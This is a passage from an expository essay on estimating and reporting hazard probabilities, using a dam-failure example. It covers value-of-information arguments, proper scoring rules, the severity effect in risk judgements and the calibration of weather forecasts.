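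Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities for much the same reason. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who wrote in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty in forecasts generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value". That overstates the loss for users whose threshold happens to suit a yes-or-no forecast, but the forecaster usually doesn't know who those users are.

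Losing the estimate does the most harm when someone has to compare hazards. An agency might have ten suspect dams and enough money to repair three. If all ten files are marked only "assume failure", the agency can't tell which dams to repair first. Writing the estimate next to the assumption in each file would take almost no effort.

### Knowing when to stop

Suppose that keeping the reservoir low costs $2 million a year in lost water and power, so the owner must decide each year whether to refill it. A new inspection then lowers the estimate to 1%. Refilling now has an expected cost of $1 million, so the owner should refill. But an owner who had recorded only "assume failure" would have no estimate to compare with the 2% threshold, and the inspection could not count against an assumption that was never based on the dam's condition. A plan can include a *trigger*, which is evidence, agreed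 in advance, that will change or end the plan. "Refill if the estimate falls below 2%" is a trigger, and it works only if someone keeps the estimate up to date.

An estimate that starts too high also makes a plan hard to end. Suppose a clean inspection is about five times as likely if the dam would hold as if it would fail. If the estimated chance of failure is 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 that the dam would hold, and a clean result raises them to about 95 to 1, or about a 1% chance of failure. If the inspectors had instead written down 30% to be on the safe side, the same result would lower their figure only to about 8%. The reservoir would stay low for another year, at a cost of $2 million, and the inspection would seem to have changed nothing. An estimate of 100% would stay at 100% after any number of clean inspections.

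### What an inspection is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. The second inspection in the earlier example has a 10% chance of finding a serious defect and raising the estimate to 41%, and a 90% chance of lowering it to 1%. The reservoir is already low, so nobody is in danger during the inspection. Without it, the owner pays $2 million to keep the water down for another year. With it, the owner has a 10% chance of paying the $2 million and a 90% chance of refilling the reservoir, which carries an expected loss of $1 million. That averages $1.1 million, so the inspection is worth up to $0.9 million to an owner who has already decided to drain.

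In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the puzzle he was answering through several earlier writers. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave a version in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. Then you notice a mark on the back, and you know that only 1 in 5 marked cards are face cards. The puzzle is why the second figure is better, when each is correct on the evidence behind it.

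Good argues that the second figure leads to better decisions on average. Someone who acts without looking has to choose one act to cover every possible finding, while someone who looks first can choose the best act for each finding. Because they can still choose the act they would have chosen without looking, their average result can't be worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes to maximise income. A government that can pick the best regime for each state will do at least as well as one that has to pick a single regime for the whole country.

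Good extended the argument to evidence a person already has by treating a look at one's own records as another free observation. So an owner who reads only the plan's summary, when the inspectors' figures are in the same folder, passes up information that can only help on average.

The theorem holds only on average. Of every hundred dams that pass the second inspection, about one would still fail, and its owner would have done better not to look. The information must also be free in every respect, including time and missed opportunities. The theorem assumes that inspecting something doesn't change it, but drilling into an earth dam to test it can weaken it, and an unusual inspection of a bank can start a run. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a crime novel, which is less fun to read once a plot summary has revealed the villain. The proof also assumes that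 people will respond sensibly to what they learn. An owner who would panic at any bad news might do better without it.

Ahmed and Salow have a stranger counterexample. A clock has no markings, and its single hand points to one of 60 positions. A quick look tells you the position only to within one place on either side. Before or after looking, you can buy a bet that the position is an odd number or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before you look, each has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. Now suppose you look when the hand is at 53. You learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even, and you lose because 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, so looking guarantees a loss.

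The puzzle arises because you can't tell exactly which evidence you have received. If you could, you would work out that only a hand at 53 leaves those three possibilities. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Another is that a person who looked would be most confident about the middle position, and so would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow claim only that inexact perception is too poorly understood for Good's theorem to be obvious. The puzzle probably matters little for dams, because the readings are written down in inspection reports.

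### Rewarding honest estimates

All this depends on the experts reporting what they really think. Weather forecasters ran into this problem early because their employers graded them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could be tempted to give whichever forecast would score well, since that was often easier to work out than the weather. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to do this.

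In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Brier's own version adds the scores for the event happening and not happening, which doubles the total. Lower scores are better. An inspector who gives a dam a 5% chance of failing scores 0.0025 if it holds and 0.9025 if it fails.

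Suppose her credence is p and she reports q. Her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by reporting her real credence. If her credence is 0.05, her expected penalty is 0.0475 for reporting 0.05, 0.11 for reporting 0.30, and 0.05 for reporting 0. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if, as here, an honest report has the best expected score.

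The squaring matters because, if the penalty were the unsquared gap, the inspector's expected penalty would be 0.095 for reporting 0.05 and only 0.05 for reporting 0. Anyone who thought a disaster less than 50% likely would then get the lowest expected penalty by reporting that it was impossible.

Brier tried his score on ten real forecasts for a period when it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 in his doubled version, where lower is better. Someone who knew only how often it would rain and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. So the forecasters got credit for telling wet days from dry ones, not just for knowing how often it rained.

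The Brier score needs many forecasts to be informative. If this one dam fails, the inspector who said 30% will score better than the one who said 5%, and the honest figure will reliably score better only over something like a hundred dams. The Brier score also barely penalizes understating the probability of very rare events. If an inspector's credence is 1% and she reports 1 in 10,000, her expected penalty rises by only about 1%. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, it rises by about 65%. For hazards as rare as the Bureau of Reclamation's, the logarithmic score gives inspectors much more reason to be careful.

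A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe, but awarding a prize only to the best scorer can undo that incentive (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). Suppose two inspectors both think the dam has a 5% chance of failing. If one reports 5%, the other can report 4% and win whenever the dam holds, which they both think is 95% likely.

### Experts with something at stake

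The inspector may also have a personal stake in the dam. Suppose she lives below it, and a failure would wipe out most of her savings, making an extra dollar worth four times as much to her. She receives a small fee minus her Brier penalty, so a higher report pays her more if the dam fails, like a small insurance policy. To get the most out of her fee, she should multiply the odds of failure by four, from 1 to 19 (5%) to 4 to 19, and report about 17%. A builder who would get rich rebuilding the dam might value an extra dollar half as much after a failure, and the same calculation would lead him to report under 3%.

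De Finetti, the statistician whom Jeffrey quoted, thought that small enough payments would avoid this sort of difficulty, because a few dollars barely change how much anyone values the next one. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the expert's wealth, apart from the payments, must also be independent of the event. In the example, a smaller fee would not help, because a dollar would still be worth four times as much to the inspector after a flood.

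*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules with lotteries and promissory notes. All three elicit an honest probability from someone who values every dollar equally, but none is reliable if the value of a dollar varies for that person and they also have a stake in the event.

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how a stake in an event affects the probability people report for it, using 301 people in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Participants in effect stated probabilities for 30 possible results of rolling two ten-sided dice, and a version of the Brier score determined their pay. Some also received a bonus if the event happened, which in one group was twice the most that anyone could earn from the score. In theory, cautious people should then understate the probability, to earn more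 from the score when they miss the bonus. Participants did understate it, generally by more when the bonus was bigger, but by less than the theory predicted. The bonus had no obvious effect for the least likely events.

That last finding is mildly reassuring, since most hazards are unlikely. But a bonus in a dice game is very different from losing a house, and Armantier and Treich expect stakes outside the laboratory to be usually hidden and far larger than any payment for accuracy. They also found that multiplying the payments by ten pushed people's answers further towards 50%. People paid a flat fee gave less biased but more erratic answers. So it may be best to pay a fixed fee to inspectors who have nothing to gain or lose from the dam.

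Even a disinterested expert may want a particular decision. Suppose a dam inspector thinks the chance of failure is 1% but worries about the town, and knows that the owner will drain the reservoir if her estimate is above 2%. Reporting 3% raises her expected Brier penalty by only 0.0004, which is unlikely to stop her. The Bureau of Reclamation's procedure handles this better because it gives her a separate place to argue for action, so she can report 1% and still explain why she would drain the reservoir.

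Scoring inspectors on their estimates can even encourage such overstatement. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash study estimates that, like the inspectors', are conditional on the decision taken. An inspector whose score counts only when the reservoir stays full can avoid any penalty by always reporting more than 2%, because the owner will then drain it. The owner could instead score her on forecasts that can be checked whether or not the reservoir is drained, such as what the next inspection will find.

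### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Scoring rules deal with what people report. Some philosophers use the same mathematics to explain what people ought to believe, even if they never report it.

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) sets aside how a belief affects a person's happiness and asks how accurately it represents the world. A yes-or-no belief is accurate if it is right, but Joyce thinks credences are more like estimates. If a baseball player gets three hits in ten attempts, two and nine are equally wrong as guesses, but two is a much better estimate. A credence similarly estimates whether a claim is true, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and is more accurate the closer it is to the right value. On this view, a rational person should aim for the credences they judge likely to be most accurate overall.

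Joyce uses this idea to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a claim is true and 20% confident that it is false, which adds up to only 80%. The average Brier penalty on the two credences is 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Changing them to 70% and 30% lowers the penalty to 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, so the second pair is more accurate either way.

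This calculation doesn't include the $100 million loss. If an inspector's evidence supports a 5% chance of failure and she persuades herself that the chance is 30% because a failure would be terrible, her evidence implies that the new credence is less accurate, with an expected penalty of 0.11 instead of 0.0475. Although nobody is paying her now, these are the same numbers as before.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed this approach furthest. Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis and Replies to Briggs, Joyce, and Kotzen*, describes its aim as finding the laws that credences must obey to avoid being irrational. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* starts from the claim that accuracy is the only fundamental source of a credence's epistemic value. Fitting the evidence also seems to be a virtue, so a defender of this view has to show either that it isn't one or that it comes from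 accuracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*.

One worry is that a person who cares only about accuracy might accept one false belief in exchange for many true ones. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* describes Hilary Greaves's example, in which a woman called Emily meets a child in a garden. More children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is 0, the other children will all come out to play. If it is 1, each will come out only if a die lands on an even number.

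Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily believes her eyes, she is right about the child in front of her but can do no better than a credence of 50% for each of the others, so her total Brier penalty is 2.5. If she makes herself certain that the child in front of her isn't there, her penalty is 1 for that child and 0 for the other ten, so the absurd belief is more accurate overall. The logarithmic rule prevents this, since its penalty for giving no credence to a truth is infinite. But if the children asked for a credence of 1% instead of 0, the absurd belief would score better under that rule too.

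Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, thinks that examples like this defeat any theory that derives what people should believe from what it is good to believe. Ethical theories with that structure nearly always allow some goods to be sacrificed for others. Berker argues that almost nobody, including the philosophers whose theories imply them, would accept all such exchanges between beliefs.

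Suppose an agency can get a large research grant only if its staff sincerely believe that a certain danger is likely. The evidence is against this, but the research would teach them a great deal about a hundred other dangers. If only the total accuracy of their beliefs matters, they should try to believe that the danger is likely.

One reply is that a credence is supposed to fit the world, so we should judge it by how well it fits, not by the effects of holding it. Emily's certainty about the child in front of her fits as badly as possible. On this view, we should judge each belief by its own accuracy rather than try to increase total accuracy by any available means. People judge inspectors the same way, since nobody would call a report on one dam accurate because it made good reports on other dams possible.

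If only accuracy has value, it is hard to explain why we shouldn't accept one inaccurate belief to gain more accuracy overall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* uses the name *veritism* for the view that only true belief has final epistemic value. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* explains how naturally veritism leads to such trades if a justified belief is one that promotes true belief. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory that gives the natural verdict in every such case.

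The bribes are a weaker objection to keeping an accurate estimate of a hazard. Even if the agency's staff were right to accept one, they would have the wrong credence about that one danger, and anyone who relied on it would choose the wrong precautions. The staff would also need to remember the accurate figure to interpret their own research.

### When no decision could change

A sceptic might still ask why anyone should investigate a hazard when no finding could change what they do. Suppose the only inspection available would move the estimate to either 4% or 6%. Both are above 2%, so the owner will keep the reservoir low whatever the result. Good's theorem supports the sceptic here. As Torsell explains, looking before acting has a strictly higher expected utility unless the same act would be best whatever one found, in which case the evidence is worth nothing to the decision. The owner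 should therefore not pay for this inspection just to decide whether to drain.

People are often too quick to conclude that nothing could change their decision. They can check by asking what the most surprising possible finding would be and what they would do about it. Circumstances can also change. If a drought raised the cost of keeping the reservoir low to $5.5 million a year, the threshold would rise to 5.5%, and estimates of 4% and 6% would lead to different decisions. An inspection can also show whether the inspectors' methods work, which matters to the owners of other dams. Still, a small chance that a finding will be useful someday has to be weighed against the cost of getting it.

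Knowing may also have some value in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* calls it fairly uncontroversial that people care about true beliefs for their practical uses, and perhaps for their own sake as well. An inspection can improve accuracy even when it changes no decision. The inspection that would move the estimate to 41% or 1% lowers the expected Brier penalty from 0.0475 to about 0.033. The one that would move it to 4% or 6% lowers the penalty only to 0.0474, so even someone who valued accuracy for its own sake might not bother with it.

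A sceptic who doesn't care about accuracy for its own sake can reasonably decline to pay for either inspection if no decision depends on the result. That justifies ending the investigation, but it gives the owner no reason to raise or lower the 5% estimate.

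## Experiments on whether danger makes an event seem likelier

The severity of a dam failure is not a good reason for the inspectors to raise their 5% estimate, but they might raise it anyway. Psychologists call this the *severity effect*, the tendency to state a higher likelihood for an event because it would be worse.

### Poisonous apples and sour ones

Some early experiments tested how people interpret vague words for probability. In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994), the psychologist Elke Weber describes one she ran with Denis Hilton, in which participants put a number on the phrase "a slight chance". Most gave a higher number for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either gave a higher number for skin cancer, apparently because it is worse.

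Probability words such as "possibly" are a poor test, however, because speakers also choose them to be polite. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, mentions telling someone that bad breath is "possibly" why others avoid them, when the speaker is fairly sure of it. A patient who suspects a doctor of softening bad news will infer a higher probability than the doctor's words suggest, and may be right to.

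Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed participants the probability in a picture instead of describing it in words. The picture was a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for a tree in a farmer's orchard. Grey trees had good apples and yellow trees had bad ones. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often ate fruit from the orchard despite his warnings. The other group read that the bad apples were only sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the girl would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which under 5%, exactly half or over 90% of the trees were bad. Participants did not have time to count the cells, but the grid they needed for the estimate stayed in view throughout.

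The poison group gave higher estimates. In the first experiment, with 73 people, severity accounted for 9% of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared). The figure fell to 4% in a repeat with 100 people and 2% in a third experiment with 227. The third experiment made the two stories more alike, which may explain some of the fall, but first estimates of an effect are often too high. Severity mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. When under 5% of the trees were bad, even the sour-apple group guessed about 13% on average.

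Two more experiments found no effect. In their scenario, a bomber running out of fuel had to drop its bomb, which would either land harmlessly in a river or explode on land. The land was a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other, and people gave about the same probability of an explosion in each. Both experiments are in Harris's thesis but not in the journal article.

### Why people might lean towards the worse outcome

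Weber's explanation is that underestimating and overestimating a danger often do different amounts of harm. Someone who underestimates the danger of the apples may let the girl play in the orchard, and she may die, whereas overestimating it only leads to an unnecessary fence. People who know that their estimate is rough therefore lean towards the less harmful mistake.

Suppose an inspector thinks a dam's true chance of failing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and she must report one figure. If reporting too low and reporting too high cost the same per percentage point, the report with the lowest expected cost is 5%. If each point too low costs four times as much as each point too high, it is 8%, because there is a four-in-five chance that the truth lies below that figure. The unequal costs alone could therefore raise her report from 5% to 8%, and an owner who put 8% into the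 cost-loss calculation would be counting the $100 million loss twice.

This explanation fits the bomber story, where the bomb will fall whatever anyone thinks, so no estimate can do harm. Harris tested it by telling all participants that the apples were poisonous and varying what the farmer could do. In one version, the farmer wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence that might itself hurt his daughter. In the other, he could do nothing more. Participants gave higher estimates when he was still deciding about the fence.

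Harris then used a story about debris falling from air force training flights over a town or over wasteland. Greater severity raised the probability estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when it had no alternative. A test of the whole pattern supported this prediction. But the difference between the two severity effects was not statistically significant by itself, so the evidence that control matters is weaker than it first appears.

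Later results make the explanation harder to accept. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, mainly tested the popular idea that people think bad things happen only to others. The usual evidence comes from asking people to compare their own risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. Suppose 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future. If the 94% who won't get it answer −1 and the 6% who will answer +3, the average is −0.76. This looks like optimism, though everyone has answered correctly. So the researchers used risks with known probabilities.

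In one experiment, 389 Americans imagined a container falling at random over a city's water supply. Depending on the version, its contents would either poison thousands of people or slightly change the taste of the water. Participants also estimated the chance of at least two sixes in four rolls of a die, an outcome that would either cost someone $100 or have no consequences. They gave higher probabilities in the harmful versions, and they did not think harm was less likely to come to themselves than to others.

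The next experiment used real money. A player would draw four times from a bag of six counters, one of them red, putting the counter back after each draw. For some of the 200 participants, drawing a red counter would cost the player £5. These participants put the chance of drawing red at least once at 46% on average, against 37% among those for whom it had no consequences. The true chance is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Both averages were too low, so having money at stake brought the estimates closer to the true chance. In a second version, which made it clearer to players that the £5 was theirs, severity had no overall effect.

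None of these games gave anyone a decision to make. If people exaggerate only when an estimate could affect what someone does, they should not have exaggerated here, but they did in two of the three experiments. Perhaps people lean towards caution by habit, even where it is useless. If so, it is hard to see why they didn't exaggerate for the bomber.

### Weather forecasters in Southeast Asia

Students and internet volunteers have little practice in stating probabilities. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, tested 363 people recruited through weather services and a meteorology college, most of whom prepared or used forecasts in their work. The pilot study had 150 participants from Indonesia and the Philippines, and the main study had 213 from those two countries as well as Malaysia and Vietnam.

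The participants used the World Meteorological Organization's warning grid, which has four rows for likelihood, from very low to high, and four columns for severity, from minimal to severe. The chosen cell sets the colour of the warning, from green to red. Each participant read about a possible effect of heavy rain or flooding, with a stated probability such as 20–40%, and clicked on the cell for the warning they would issue. They could show an event's severity by choosing a column, so they had no need to exaggerate its likelihood.

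Many forecasters in the main study still chose higher likelihood rows for severe effects than for minor ones with the same stated probabilities. Severity accounted for 17% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. That is far more than in the apple experiments, but the figures are not comparable, because each forecaster judged both severe and minor effects. This design removes differences between people, so a small but consistent shift can produce a large percentage.

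The effect was clear in Vietnam and Indonesia, but the researchers did not detect it in Malaysia or the Philippines. Severe events received higher ratings overall from 79% of participants in Vietnam, 61% in Indonesia, 52% in Malaysia and 47% in the Philippines. Random clicking would produce a figure somewhat under half, so the Malaysian and Philippine results are about what chance would give. But with only 23 Malaysian and 32 Filipino participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

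The Indonesian forecasters showed the effect in the main study and the Filipinos did not, the reverse of the pilot. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that language might explain the main study's results, because the Malaysians and Filipinos answered in English. But the Filipinos had also answered the pilot in English. The invitation sent to Filipino forecasters for the main study also included the research questions by mistake, which may have made them wary.

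The researchers also compared each likelihood rating with the same forecaster's severity rating for the event. The two rose together in every country and in both studies. This is weaker evidence for a severity effect, because anything that made an event seem alarming, including a misreading of the question, could raise both ratings.

The team expected the effect to grow when forecasters issued two warnings about the same event, three days ahead and one day ahead, but it didn't. They also expected an early forecast of severe damage to raise the likelihood rating on the final day, after the forecast had become less severe. This happened in Indonesia and Vietnam but not overall. Even in those countries, the higher ratings may have been reasonable, because an early forecast of a violent storm is still some evidence about the storm.

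Forecasters then took the part of the public and turned finished warnings back into percentages. Those in Indonesia and Vietnam gave higher percentages for severe events at every likelihood level. Malaysian forecasters did so for "medium" and "high" warnings, and Filipino forecasters did not do so reliably at any level. The likelihood of a severe event could therefore be exaggerated twice, first by the forecaster and then by the public. For example, a forecaster might label a 50% chance of a severe flood "medium" but the same chance of a minor flood "low". A town council might then read "medium" as 70% because the flood would be severe.

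Most forecasters did not seem to know that they were doing this. The researchers described a severe event with a low likelihood and asked them to choose between two warnings, one that changed only the severity column and one that also moved up a likelihood row. In each country, between 17% and 32% of forecasters chose the second. How often people said they would do this was almost uncorrelated with how often they had done it (0.03). Liefgreen and colleagues warn that they did not design the questions mainly to test self-knowledge. A forecaster who exaggerates a few times in twenty judgements might also truthfully say that they usually don't.

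The effect could have causes other than caution. Severe events are rare, and a 40% chance is high for an event that normally happens 20% of the time, so forecasters may have used "medium" to mean "much likelier than usual". The team says its unpublished work finds the effect even when the usual frequency is the same. Some forecasters might also have moved up a row to get a more urgent colour, but the team's analysis suggests this wasn't the main cause.

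The researchers don't think the effect shows that forecasters are bad at their jobs. They accept that accurate probabilities would be best in an ideal world, because people who use warnings have different thresholds for acting. But they argue that because real forecasts are imperfect, leaning towards the less serious mistake can be rational, especially when the forecaster is unsure. That is a fair defence of a forecaster who has to choose between warning and saying nothing. It is less convincing for a grid with a separate column for severity, because its users can allow for the harm themselves.

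### Does the estimate change, or only the message?

The forecasters saw the probability on the screen, so they may have exaggerated it only when passing it on. In the apple experiments, people had to estimate the probability themselves. Harris divides this process into gathering evidence, forming a private estimate and reporting it. Everyone had the same evidence, so severity must have affected either the private estimate or the report.

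Harris thinks the private estimate is the more likely answer, partly because of a bargaining experiment by William Bottom and Paul Paese. Pairs of people bargained over a used truck, and each privately wrote down a guess at the other's limit. The guesses tended to favor the guesser, even though the opponent never saw them. After hearing the real limits, some people still believed their own guesses and decided that their opponents were lying.

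Weber describes a similar tendency in people judging the "true" price of a used car, a task that involves no danger. In her illustration, a mechanic values a car at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's valuation 70% of the weight yields $2,150. Given the same two valuations, someone judging for the buyer worries about paying too much and might say $2,025, while someone judging for the seller might say $2,275.

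Other evidence suggests that people change only what they say, not what they believe. In a 1966 experiment by Paul Slovic, some participants who were earning money for accuracy deliberately overstated the probability of an outcome that would cost them money, as a kind of insurance. The inspector who lived below the dam had the same incentive. The fence experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the farmer asked for the estimate only when he could still act, and people may adjust the answer they give when they know a worried father will use it.

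A better test would pay people for the accuracy of a private probability estimate, measured by the Brier score, and let them send the farmer a separate warning. If only the warning rose with the danger, they would be exaggerating on purpose. If the private estimate rose too, even though that cost them money, they would probably have come to believe the event was likelier. This matters to anyone relying on an expert because an inspector can remove a safety margin when asked only if she knows she added it.

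People may also think that some shifts in belief are justified. In 2021 the psychologists Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo reported three studies of what people think others ought to believe when the evidence supports one conclusion and morality seems to favour another, as when loyalty to a friend accused of a crime conflicts with the evidence. Participants often treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for belief. They required less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one, much as supporters of pragmatic encroachment would. Sometimes they thought that a person should hold a belief for its moral value even though the evidence for it was poor, which is closer to Rinard's view.

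Evidentialists therefore can't assume that ordinary people agree with them, although most of the Southeast Asian forecasters chose to leave the likelihood unchanged when asked directly.

### Giving the probability along with the advice

Experts who don't exaggerate need another way to get people to take unlikely dangers seriously. One possibility is to tell people the probability. Officials have often avoided this for fear of confusing the public, and several experiments have tested whether that fear is justified.

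In three experiments that the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, participants ran a road maintenance company. They saw forecasts of the overnight low temperature and chose either to pay for salting the roads or to risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. Some also saw advice about whether to salt, much like an official warning, and others saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecasts more, and large forecasting errors did less harm to their decisions.

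False alarms are a particular problem for advice given without a probability, since even sound warnings about unlikely hazards usually prove unnecessary. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used another road-salting task to test whether false alarms make people ignore advice. They found that false alarms had a moderate effect of this kind among 354 participants, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance or decisions, but adding the probability improved both. This is useful to forecasters because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to warn less often, which means missing more real dangers.

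In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) compared advice and probabilities in a simpler game, with 240 students in the main study. In each of 100 rounds, players could either risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fixed price to avoid the risk. The price was 25 tokens for some players and 75 for others. Everyone knew that the probability of a loss averaged 50%. Before each round, some players saw the probability for that round, some saw advice to pay or to take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither.

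With the price at 75, a player who knows only the average should take the risk, since the expected loss is 50 tokens, so advice to pay warns that this round is unusually dangerous. With the price at 25, the player should normally pay, and the unusual advice is to take the risk because this round is safe enough. Advice alone was better than probabilities at keeping players to their normal choice, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should, because players lost faith in advice alone more readily after it had seemed wrong. Giving players both kept most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up study, explaining how the advice was worked out did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

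These results support writing the estimate next to a planning assumption, as suggested for the ten dams in the previous section. They also show that giving only a probability is not always best, because people sometimes ignore it when plain advice would have led them to a better decision.

Probabilities have helped people make decisions in more than one kind of experiment. Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues (2012), in *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts*, paid students at the University of Exeter for choosing the more likely statements about the temperature up to five days ahead. Students who were shown the forecast's uncertainty chose better on average, and they answered faster from a graph than from a table. Grounds, in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, asked whether everyone can use such information equally well. In a related 2018 paper with Joslyn, everyone except people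 with extremely low numeracy made better decisions with probabilities, and no group made worse ones.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) proposes that, for hazards that cause many alarms, volcano alerts be presented as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, instead of as predictions of an eruption. This seems sensible, but a rating that stays at "raised" for years could become as easy to ignore as a series of false alarms.

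### Small payments and imaginary disasters

Players in these games gained very little by using the forecasts. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, 1,000 tokens were worth a dollar. If every probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely, a player who used the forecasts perfectly could expect to save only about 3 tokens a round compared with one who ignored them and always made the normal choice. That is about 31 cents over a session in which players earned $17 on average, so students who ignored a warning may have thought that using it wasn't worth the trouble. Players also found out after every round whether the loss had occurred and could do better in the next, whereas people living below a dam may get only one serious warning in their lives.

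Imagining a poisoned child is also a weak substitute for fearing a real poisoning. Real fear might make people exaggerate the probability of harm far more than the few points seen in the laboratory, or refuse to think about the danger at all. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, though officials had warned them of "certain death". Some may have had nowhere to go or no way to get there, so their staying doesn't show that they thought the storm was unlikely to hit them. To find out what they believed, someone would have had to ask them for a probability before the storm arrived.

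The weather professionals in Southeast Asia also faced no consequences for a false alarm in the experiment. In practice, a red warning can close schools and businesses, and the forecaster who issued it may have to explain a false alarm to an angry mayor. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that a forecaster in that position might understate the likelihood of a severe event rather than overstate it.

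## Forecasts that lean towards caution

Unlike the warnings in the Southeast Asian experiment, everyday forecasts have real consequences, and researchers can compare them with what happened. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If their forecasts are consistently too high or too low, they may have mixed a precaution into the estimates.

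### Rain

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts that the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, published on its website between November 2004 and January 2006. The forecasts covered 42 places and up to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But more than a quarter of same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions.

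Suppose a market trader can spend $10 on a cover to protect goods worth $100 from rain. Buying the cover makes financial sense if the chance of rain is above 10%, so a trader who sees a 20% forecast will buy it. But if it rains after only 5.5% of such forecasts, the trader spends $10 to prevent an average loss of $5.50. The forecasts were unreliable in the range where many users need them most, because all the thresholds that Richardson lists for trades such as drying raisins and gritting roads are below 13%.

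The usual explanation for this "wet bias" is that people forgive an unexpected fine day but blame the forecaster when rain ruins their picnic. *Tut Tut Tut Looks Like Rain* (2012), a blog post, quotes an article that makes this point and describes the bias as common among commercial forecasters. Local television stations have the worst reputation for it. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), which summarises a chapter of Nate Silver's book on prediction, reports how often it rained after a forecast of a 100% chance of rain. The figure was 98% for the National Weather Service, the US government forecaster, 92% for the Weather Channel and 68% for a local station.

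This comparison is weaker evidence of a wet bias than it looks. A 100% forecast can be wrong only by being too wet, so a station that was merely overconfident would get the same result. Detecting a bias requires the whole range of forecasts. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) covers about a year of forecasts in Oklahoma City, where two media outlets gave numerical chances of rain up to a week ahead. Both outlets' average forecasts were below the actual frequency of rain, and the gap generally grew the further ahead they forecast. It rained after about 12% of their 0% forecasts. At seven days ahead, rain followed one outlet's 0% forecasts slightly more often than its 20% forecasts.

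A forecaster's lean towards caution can also change over time. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked nearly 13 million forecasts from late 2008 to late 2010. In the warm months, the Weather Channel's day-ahead precipitation probabilities were less than 1 percentage point too high on average, down from about 6 points in the earlier study. In the cool months, the excess had grown from about 1 point to 3. A viewer who still discounted the channel's summer forecasts by the old amount would have been discounting them too much.

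The National Weather Service's forecasts ran low in the same study. For three days ahead in the warm months, its average forecast chance of rain was 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Part of the gap is probably because the Service usually left out chances below 20%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero, as most readers would.

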